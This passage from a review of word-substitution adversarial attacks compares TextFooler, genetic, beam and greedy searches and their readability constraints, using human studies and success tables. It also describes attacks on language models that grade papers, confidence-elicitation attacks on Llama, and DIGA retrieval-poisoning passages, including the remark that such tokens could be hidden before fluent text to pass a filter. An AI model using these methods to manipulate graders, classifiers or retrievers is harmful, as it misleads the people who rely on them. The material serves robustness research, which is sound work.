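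The researchers also mixed original reviews with reviews altered by TextFooler and asked people which ones a computer had changed. People flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals, and 69.2% of their answers were correct.

### Tightening the tests until readers agree

Morris and colleagues then used human judgments to set the thresholds. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. Keeping that minimum fixed, they generated texts at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same.

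TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these two thresholds and a rule that LanguageTool must find no new errors. Its sentence encoder is a version of BERT trained on similarity, so 0.98 may not be the right threshold for another encoder.

The ratings for meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on long film reviews, from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp reviews and from 3.37 to 4.18 on short film reviews. People also found it harder to tell altered texts from originals, and the share of correct answers fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The share of texts with new grammatical errors fell to zero, but only because LanguageTool was used both to filter the texts and to check them for errors afterward.

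The three strict tests eliminated most of the attack's success. The table shows success rates against BERT with TextFooler's original tests, with all three strict tests, and with each strict test removed in turn.

| Tests | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | Entailment (SNLI) | Entailment (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
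| All three strict tests | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| No grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence encoder | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word-vector test | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word-vector test restricts the attack most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of long film reviews, slightly more often than TextFooler, whose tests are much looser. A sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 alone therefore hardly restricts attacks on long texts. The same threshold had more effect on short reviews, which average about 20 words and so give the attack fewer words to choose from.

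But a test that blocks many attacks doesn't necessarily improve the text. Morris and colleagues didn't collect new ratings after removing each test, so the table shows how many attacks each test blocks but not how much it improves readability.

Chiang and Lee found that the strict thresholds often lead TFAdjusted to change only a word's form. Other forms of a word pass a cosine test more easily than its synonyms do, and LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. In one news story, "Chavez Recall Vote" became "Chavez Recall Voted", and "turmoil in world oil market" became "turmoil in world oil marketed". Both changes passed all of TFAdjusted's tests. Readers can still recover the meaning, which may help explain the good ratings, but they would be unlikely to think a journalist wrote these phrases.

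The low success rates show that most of TextFooler's success depended on substitutions that fall short of the standard its designers had set. They don't prove that BERT would resist nearly all good synonyms. A cosine threshold of 0.9 excludes many valid substitutes along with the bad ones, and an attack with a better source of synonyms might succeed more often.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion about four attacks on BERT. They asked people to rate individual substitutions, then used a probabilistic analysis to estimate that between 96% and 99% of complete texts do not preserve the meaning. The share can be this high even if many substitutions are acceptable. If half were acceptable and a text had five independent ones, only about 3% of texts would be free of bad substitutions.

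Hauser and colleagues also reduced the attacks' success rates to below 5% by training BERT on similarly altered data and adding a post-processing step. This supports their view that the attacks work mainly by giving the model poor text.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The studies of the original attacks were small and covered one or two attacks each. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about nine attacks, using film and restaurant reviews of up to 50 words. The table gives the share of texts people labeled correctly, the share they thought a computer had altered, and the average rating for how well the meaning was preserved.

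| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correct label | Thought altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia's version of the genetic attack | Word vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Improved genetic algorithm | Word vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov's greedy attack | Word vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
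| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Overall, people gave 71.9% of the altered texts the correct label. The paper concludes that readers saw the other 28.1% as belonging to a different class. But people also mislabeled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for the difference of about 17 percentage points.

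The source of the substitutes seems to matter a great deal. Readers labelled texts from the four attacks that use word vectors about as accurately as unaltered text, probably because counter-fitting keeps antonyms apart. They did little better than chance on texts from BAE and CLARE, although they suspected these texts less often than most others. BERT's substitutes tend to sound natural while changing what the review says.

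The particle-swarm attack takes its words from fixed lists, so crossover is only as safe as those lists. Readers mislabeled more than a third of its texts, which suggests that the lists contain many words that change the opinion a text expresses.

Comparing the two genetic attacks gives only a rough test of editing the same word repeatedly. Jia's version forbids repeated edits, while the improved algorithm allows up to five per word. Readers suspected the improved algorithm's texts more often, but its rating for meaning was only 0.09 lower and its labels were slightly better. The attacks also differ in crossover and other rules, so this is weak evidence that repeated edits did much harm in texts this short.

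The researchers picked texts evenly from ranges between 0% and 40% of words changed, so heavily edited texts appeared more often than they would in normal use. This gave an advantage to both genetic attacks, which can change at most 20% of the words. Across all the texts, a higher share of changed words made readers more suspicious and the meaning less clear, but had no detectable effect on whether readers chose the correct label. This supports limiting changes to avoid suspicion, but not to keep the label the same.

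People could often find the edits. In texts that they thought a computer had altered, they identified 45% of the changed words without knowing how many there were. In a separate task where they knew the number, they found 52%. They were much more likely to suspect unclear texts, and thought a computer had altered 87% of the texts with the lowest clarity rating and 26% of those with the highest.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors, and that they noticed fewer errors as more words were changed. These surprising results probably come from an error in coding the answers. Participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant the grammar was good. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, correcting this would reverse both results, and they would make sense.

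The figures for individual attacks support this explanation. BERT-Attack has the lowest reported share of texts with errors (23.7%), but the highest share that people said had added errors when they saw the original alongside the altered text (55.4%). CLARE has the highest share on the first question (53.8%) and the lowest on the second (16.4%). The two questions concerned different texts, but a complete reversal is unlikely to be a coincidence.

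The answers to the side-by-side question don't have this problem. People found new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms.

### What a similarity of 0.98 means in a long document

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that grade research papers. A paper is too long to search in full, so they first asked the model for a review and looked for passages in the paper that shared wording with it. They then edited only those passages to raise the grades.

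Lin and colleagues used BERTScore to measure the similarity between original and altered text, which averaged 0.983 for BERT-Attack and 0.989 for TextFooler. They sensibly scored only the sentences that had changed. An average over a whole paper would be almost meaningless, because if one of 300 sentences changed completely and scored 0, the average would still be 299/300, or 0.997.

However, the same dilution happens within a sentence. One of the papers contained the claim that a model could help with "implicit relation discovery", and BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". Changing that one word in a 20-word sentence reversed the technical claim. As a simplification, suppose the score averages how well each word matches. If 19 words match perfectly and "explicit" scores 0.6 against "implicit", the average is (19 + 0.6)/20 = 0.98.

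Lin and colleagues found that human reviews of different papers had an average BERTScore of 0.847, slightly higher than the 0.840 for reviews of the same paper. A score of 0.85 may therefore show only that two texts belong to the same genre. An attack that rewrote sentences in a biblical style scored 0.856, so its score is weak evidence that it preserved their meaning.

TFAdjusted's 0.98 is a minimum that every text must reach, and Morris and colleagues chose it by asking readers. The 0.98 in the peer-review study is an average on a different measure, which the researchers measured afterward without human judgments of meaning.

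They did test whether people could find the edits, with 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. Given a clean paper and an altered one, 72% couldn't say which one BERT-Attack had altered, and half of those who chose, only about four people, were right. When told that a paper contained a BERT-Attack edit, only 8% found the right paragraph, compared with 26% for TextFooler and 96% for DeepWordBug's misspellings.

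These edits were much harder to find than those in the short reviews Dyrmishi tested, where people identified about half the altered words. A reader who has to search an entire paper is likely to miss one plausible word. But an unnoticed edit can still change the meaning. "Explicit relation discovery" looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the original wording, which makes the error more harmful to a reader who relies on the paper.

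### Language models as judges

A language model could be used instead of a human reader to check whether each candidate keeps the original meaning. It might well detect that "explicit" contradicts "implicit", which a similarity score can miss. But the attack would then search for edits that mislead both this model and the victim model, just as it finds verb forms that LanguageTool misses.

The peer-review study gives some reason for concern because the models it attacked were acting as judges. GPT-4o graded each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, and TextFooler raised the total by an average of 4.7 points. Lin and colleagues counted any rise of at least one point as a success, and TextFooler succeeded on 92% of papers.

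Some of that rise may be chance, because the model's answers varied somewhat at random and the attack kept the best result from about 50 queries. Grading the unaltered paper 50 times and keeping the highest total would also have produced a rise, but the study didn't make that comparison. Its four models are also well behind current ones, and grading a paper is a different task from comparing two sentences. Still, the results are a reason to test a language-model judge against human readers before using it as a constraint, as Morris and colleagues did with their thresholds.

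### A threshold as a stopping rule

A similarity threshold can also determine when an attack stops editing. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, use it this way in TDOA, an attack for models whose possible labels aren't fixed in advance. TDOA trains a substitute for the victim model and replaces words one at a time, starting with the most influential. It returns the text after t* edits, where

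t* = min { t : sim(xₜ, x) ≤ 0.94 or f(xₜ) ≠ f(x) }.

Here x is the original text, xₜ is the text after t edits, and f is the label from the substitute model. The attack stops as soon as the label changes or the similarity falls to 0.94 or lower.

Stopping the attack once the similarity falls below 0.94 limits further damage but doesn't keep the final text above that threshold. Suppose the similarity after each of four edits is 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91, and the label hasn't changed. The attack stops after the fourth edit and returns the text at 0.91. With a constraint, the attack would have rejected that edit and either kept the text at 0.95 or tried a different word. The final edit can do any amount of damage because the rule checks the similarity only after the attack has made the edit.

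With a single query per text, TDOA's average similarity in its main classification experiments was between 0.96 and 0.98, so most runs probably stopped because the label changed. In its translation experiments, the average was about 0.87. If the threshold was still 0.94, many of those texts must have ended below it. If TDOA returned the previous version whenever the similarity fell below the threshold, the stopping rule would become a constraint, but some attacks that now succeed would fail.

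## Comparing search methods under the same readability rules

When a new attack fools a model more often than an older one, the reason may be a better search or looser rules. The paper that introduced TextFooler reported a higher success rate than the 2018 genetic attack's, but TextFooler also accepted substitutes much further from the original words, so its greedy search may not explain the difference. Yoo and colleagues point to a worse case, a 2019 sampling attack whose designers claimed it beat the genetic attack even though they set no constraint on meaning.

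Applying the same rules to each search method also helps show whether crossover is worth the extra computation. A genetic search can take thousands of queries per text, and when the rules cover the whole text, every child needs an extra test.

### Swapping the searches

Morris and colleagues ran both searches under both sets of rules, with BERT as the victim model, on 1,000 short film reviews. The greedy search ranks the words by how much the victim's output changes when each one is removed. It then goes down the list once, replacing each word with the most misleading permitted substitute, until the label changes. The loose rules in the table are from TextFooler, and the strict ones are from TFAdjusted.

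| | Greedy, loose rules | Genetic, loose rules | Greedy, strict rules | Genetic, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 91.1% | 95.0% | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Words changed | 18.9% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Queries per text | 77 | 3,226 | 27 | 4,432 |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | – | – | 4.06 | 4.11 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser rules. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the rules moved it by more than 80.

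Even the four-point difference between the two searches is uncertain. The same paper gives TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews as 91.1% in one place and 86.6% in another, without explanation. Both figures should be for the same attack, but they differ by 4.5 points.

The genetic search used 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under the loose rules and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Under the strict rules, it succeeded on 1.4 percentage points more texts, or about 14 in 1,000. If the averages cover every text, each extra success took about 315,000 queries. The genetic search probably uses more queries under strict rules because it fails more often, and a failed run goes through all its rounds. The greedy search uses fewer because it has fewer substitutes to try.

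Under the strict rules, readers rated the meaning of the two sets of texts almost equally, so the genetic search did no visible harm. But the comparison doesn't show that crossover helped, because the genetic search also had a population and a much larger budget.

### Keeping several texts without mixing them

Beam search provides a closer test of crossover, because it also keeps several candidates but never mixes them. With a beam of width b, it works as follows:

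1. It starts with the original text.
2. It makes every permitted single substitution in every text it has kept, and scores all the results.
3. If the best result fools the victim, it returns that text. Otherwise, it keeps the b texts with the highest scores and goes back to step 2.

With a beam width of 1, the search is greedy and reconsiders every word after each edit, whereas TextFooler makes a single pass. *BeamAttack* (2023) argues that keeping only one text leads to dead ends and more substitutions than necessary. Its version chooses which texts to keep from both the previous round and the new one.

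For a text of W words with T substitutes each, beam search with beam width b takes on the order of b · W² · T queries. A genetic search with p candidates and g rounds takes on the order of g · p · T, regardless of text length. Beam search therefore needs few queries for a sentence but many for a long review.

Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods in 15 settings. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and BERT alone on entailment. For each model and dataset, they drew substitutes from word vectors, HowNet and WordNet in turn. Within each setting, every search method had to follow the same similarity and part-of-speech rules.

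Beam search with a width of 8 succeeded more often than the genetic search in 12 of the 15 settings, equally often in two, and less often in one, by two texts out of 500. The genetic search also used more queries in 11 of the 15. The table gives some of the results for BERT, with the average number of queries in parentheses.

| Texts and source of substitutes | Greedy (width 1) | Beam (width 8) | Genetic | Particle swarm |
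|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, word vectors | 39.5% (810) | 42.7% (5,546) | 37.6% (5,098) | 47.2% (20,279) |
| Yelp reviews, HowNet | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.6% (19,810) | 89.3% (11,015) | 96.6% (62,346) |
| Short film reviews, word vectors | 20.6% (35) | 21.8% (175) | 21.8% (516) | 21.8% (2,413) |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 78.6% (214) | 81.2% (632) | 80.0% (1,670) | 82.4% (2,039) |
| Entailment, word vectors | 19.8% (7) | 20.1% (18) | 20.0% (78) | 20.1% (1,248) |

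On Yelp reviews, even the greedy search beat the genetic one, with at most a third of the queries. This is probably because the genetic search picks one random word per child, while greedy and beam search try every word before choosing. Most words in a long review have little effect on the prediction, so most of the random picks are wasted.

Particle swarm search also copies words between texts, yet it had the highest success rate on Yelp reviews, which complicates the case against mixing. On average, its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search's and it used 6.3 times as many queries, excluding one extreme setting. But its mutation step generates substitutes for every word before choosing one, much as beam search does, so its lead may not come from mixing.

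The search also affects readability when the rules are equal. Yoo's team compared the quality of texts that every method had attacked successfully. These are the averages for BERT on Yelp reviews with substitutes from word vectors:

| Search | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (width 8) | 3.2% | 0.950 | 20% |
| Greedy (width 1) | 3.4% | 0.948 | 22% |
| Genetic | 5.1% | 0.936 | 34% |
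| Particle swarm | 6.6% | 0.929 | 47% |
| TextFooler's ranking | 6.9% | 0.928 | 47% |
| Words in random order | 8.2% | 0.920 | 59% |

All these texts passed the same tests, but the constraints set only a minimum standard, and a search that needs fewer edits exceeds it by more. Beam search picks the most damaging edits it can find, so it needs only a few. The genetic search adds an edit to nearly every child, even one that helps only a little. Restoring original words afterward would probably narrow the gap, but none of these searches did so.

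The gap is small in short texts. On entailment, beam search changed 5.6% of the words and the genetic search 5.7%. TextFooler's ranking needed only 189 queries per Yelp review, but it succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews and changed twice as many words as beam search.

### How little strict rules leave to search

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, replied that Yoo's comparison hardly tests searching. They added a method that goes through the words in random order, replaces each with a random permitted substitute, and keeps the substitute if it brings the victim model closer to an error. It repeats this until the predicted label changes or it reaches a limit. The table compares this method with two other searches on short film reviews, with BERT as the victim. The strict rules are those Yoo's team used with word vectors.

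| Search | Success, strict rules (queries) | Success, no rules (queries) | Words changed, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random picks | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 37.5% |
| Genetic | 19.4% (2,659) | 99.6% (2,579) | 10.3% |
| Beam (width 8) | 21.8% (175) | 100% (2,504) | 8.9% |

Under the strict rules, random picking came within about two points of the genetic search and used less than 1% of the queries. (It had one advantage, since it could edit the same word more than once and the others couldn't.)

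This is because few substitutes remain. Berger and colleagues counted the neighbors of all 65,713 words in the counter-fitted vectors. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, a word has 0.72 neighbors on average. Words with at least one neighbor have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words have any.

If these averages held for a 20-word review, five or six of its words would have substitutes. With 2.63 substitutes each, five words allow 3.63⁵ ≈ 630 combinations and six allow about 2,300. An attacker could test them all with fewer queries than a full run of the genetic search can use. The similarity and part-of-speech rules further reduce the number of combinations.

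Without readability rules, nearly every search method succeeds, so the success rate is little help in comparing them. They differ more in how much of the text they change. Random picking changed more than a third of the words, and beam search changed fewer than a tenth.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict and the victim models too easy to fool for useful research on search methods. But Morris and colleagues chose the minimum cosine of 0.9 because readers rejected looser substitutions. Lowering it would give the search methods more substitutions to choose from but make the resulting text worse.

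In Yoo's tests on short film reviews, the choice of search method mattered much more with HowNet than with word vectors. Success against BERT ranged from 48.8% for replacing words in random order to 82.4% for the particle swarm with HowNet, but only from 17.0% to 21.8% with word vectors. HowNet also supplied the substitutes for the particle-swarm texts that Dyrmishi's readers mislabeled more than a third of the time. Those texts didn't have to meet Yoo's similarity rule, but they are a reason to doubt that HowNet's extra options are good ones. A fairer test of search methods would need a large supply of substitutes that readers accept.

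### A genetic attack with fewer rules than its rivals

GAversary, the 2026 attack by Singh and colleagues, shows why search methods still need to be compared under the same rules. Each cell gives the victim model's accuracy after the attack, followed by the share of words changed.

| Victim and texts | Accuracy before | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 76.8% | 44.3%, 13.7% | 27.6%, 12.9% | 5.8%, 21.4% |
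| BERT, film reviews | 84.2% | 59.8%, 12.0% | 36.5%, 13.7% | 19.5%, 20.7% |
| Convolutional network, news | 91.6% | 82.2%, 8.5% | 73.9%, 6.7% | 56.9%, 13.1% |
| BERT, news | 95.1% | 82.9%, 7.7% | 81.6%, 7.3% | 73.2%, 12.3% |

GAversary is the strongest attack in every row, and Singh and colleagues credit its genetic search. But it has no part-of-speech or similarity rule, whereas BAE and A2T must meet a minimum sentence similarity. It also changes far more words, so we can't tell from these results how much of its advantage comes from the search.

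Crossover probably contributed little. Each starting text already has up to five edits, and a successful attack on a film review of average length changes about four words. GAversary used an average of 92 queries against the convolutional network, enough to score a population of 20 four times or a population of 60 once (the paper gives both sizes). Most successful attacks must therefore have ended within a few rounds, if they got past the starting population at all.

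Some of the substitutions are plainly wrong. In one review, "figures from the real-life story" became "numerals from the real-life story", "to portray" became "to describes", and a "dramatic" piece of filmmaking became a "whopping" one. In others, a director "undone by his pretensions" was "conquered" by them, and emotions cascaded "over per screen". A part-of-speech rule would have rejected "per" for "the", but it would probably have allowed "whopping" and "conquered". The paper lists "the" among the words GAversary never edits, but this exclusion evidently failed.

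BAE's rules didn't give it better substitutes than GAversary's in the same reviews. BAE changed "tears" to "greed" and "powerful" to "short", where GAversary chose "crying" and "emphatic". Singh and colleagues are right that their attack sometimes stays closer to the original meaning. They could test how good the search itself is by running it under the rules of BAE or A2T, which would be easy because they built GAversary in TextAttack.

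### Training on strict and loose examples

Developers also add adversarial texts to training data to make a model more robust. Strict readability rules should help by removing texts whose labels no longer fit, but they leave far fewer texts to train on.

Morris and colleagues used TextFooler and TFAdjusted to attack all 9,595 film reviews in a training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial reviews and TFAdjusted only 825. The researchers added each set separately to the original data and trained BERT for ten rounds from each of five random starting points. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered test reviews, and TFAdjusted's raised it slightly.

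The quantity of examples, as well as their quality, may be part of the reason. With TextFooler's reviews, about 43% of the training data was altered text, compared with 8% for TFAdjusted's. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler reviews would have separated the effects of quality and quantity, but the researchers don't report such a test.

Neither set made BERT significantly more robust when the researchers attacked it again. This agrees with the 2018 result from Alzantot's team but contradicts the TextFooler paper, which reported an improvement. Robustness varied a lot between training runs, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the TextFooler team may have trained one model of each kind and been lucky. Jia's certified training, which doesn't rely on added examples, did produce a large gain in robustness.

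The number of queries a search needs also matters more in training than in a single attack. At the average query counts from the search swap, attacking 9,595 reviews under the strict rules would take about 260,000 queries with the greedy search and 42.5 million with the genetic search.

### Tests on large language models

BERT and the LSTM are old, small classifiers. Attacks on commercial language models also usually have to be hard-label. When Wang and colleagues tested TDOA on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, they had access only to the models' final answers.

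Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, got around this by asking the model how sure it was. Their attack asks for up to 20 guesses at the label and a confidence for each guess, from "Lowest" to "Highest". It converts the answers to points, which gives each label c a total αc, and estimates the label's probability as

μc = αc / Σ αⱼ.

If "positive" earns 60 of 80 points, its estimated probability is 0.75. The attack then runs a greedy search without crossover, replacing up to five randomly chosen words one at a time and keeping each synonym that lowers the estimate for the current label.

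The altered text must have an angular similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. This is almost exactly equivalent to TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity of 0.878, which corresponds to an angle of about 28.6 degrees and therefore an angular similarity of 1 − 28.6/180 ≈ 0.84.

The attack lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on short film reviews from 90.6% to 72.7%. Across two models and three tasks, it succeeded on 18% to 46% of texts. It succeeded on at most 20% of short reviews, whereas TextFooler fooled BERT about 90% of the time under a similar sentence rule. Part of the difference comes from the first attack being weaker, since it could change only five words and had to rely on the model's own estimates.

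Even these results include poor text. In one example, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women". Llama's classification changed from positive to negative, but few readers would accept the new sentence. The average perplexity of successfully attacked reviews rose from 70 to 111.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the same weakness in other synonym-swapping attacks, which produced unnatural queries with high perplexity despite their constraints on meaning. Attacks that used a language model to rewrite the query succeeded more often and produced more natural queries. This weakens the usual case for word-level attacks over whole-sentence rewrites.

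Synonym swaps can also make a model look less reliable than it is. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers, and random synonym swaps changed its grades more than typos did. But the model sometimes marked an answer wrong because the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, and a human grader might have done the same.

Typos leave less doubt about the meaning, and they still cause recent models to make mistakes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one wrong character in 10% of the words of each question, choosing the words and characters at random, with no search. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

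| Model | Clean text | Neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" did little harm to the open models, so prompt length isn't the problem. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments, and Zhu and colleagues found that these fragments draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question.

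The largest losses were on arithmetic word problems, where most of the failures involved numbers. If the typos could fall on digits, some of these failures do not show a weakness in the model, because the typo changed the problem itself. For example, swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, and no reader could tell that the problem had changed.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of damage. They made random changes, including typos and altered spacing, to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts also judged the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of cases, the question kept all the information needed to answer it. The most harmful kind of word-level change still lowered performance by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

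Larger models cope better with typos but still lose accuracy, according to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025). These typos were all random, so an attacker who searched for the most harmful ones under the same limits would probably lower accuracy further. None of these studies compares a genetic search with a simpler one under the same rules, so the evidence against crossover still comes from tests on the older classifiers.

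### When nobody has to read the text

Crossover suits some attacks much better. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic search called DIGA to write passages that a retriever will return for many questions. Each passage has 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and doesn't have to resemble an original text. Its fitness is the cosine similarity between its vector and the average vector of a group of questions.

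In tests, reordering the words of a sentence, or even reversing them, hardly changed its vector. The vector depends mostly on which tokens a passage contains, so DIGA can cut two passages at a random point and swap their ends without checking grammar. Separating "films" from "are" doesn't weaken the attack if word order barely affects the retriever. Mutation is more likely to replace common tokens than rare, informative ones.

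The resulting passages are strings of tokens with high perplexity. With 50 of them in a collection of medical documents, at least one appeared among the top 20 results for 44.3% of test questions. HotFlip, which uses the retriever's internal gradients and no crossover, reached 71.2% but took 8.6 times as long. Vec2Text, which produces more natural text, reached 38.7%.

Anyone reading one of DIGA's passages would immediately notice something was wrong. The researchers note that an attacker could place the tokens before a longer, fluent text, which would lower the overall perplexity and might get past a simple filter.
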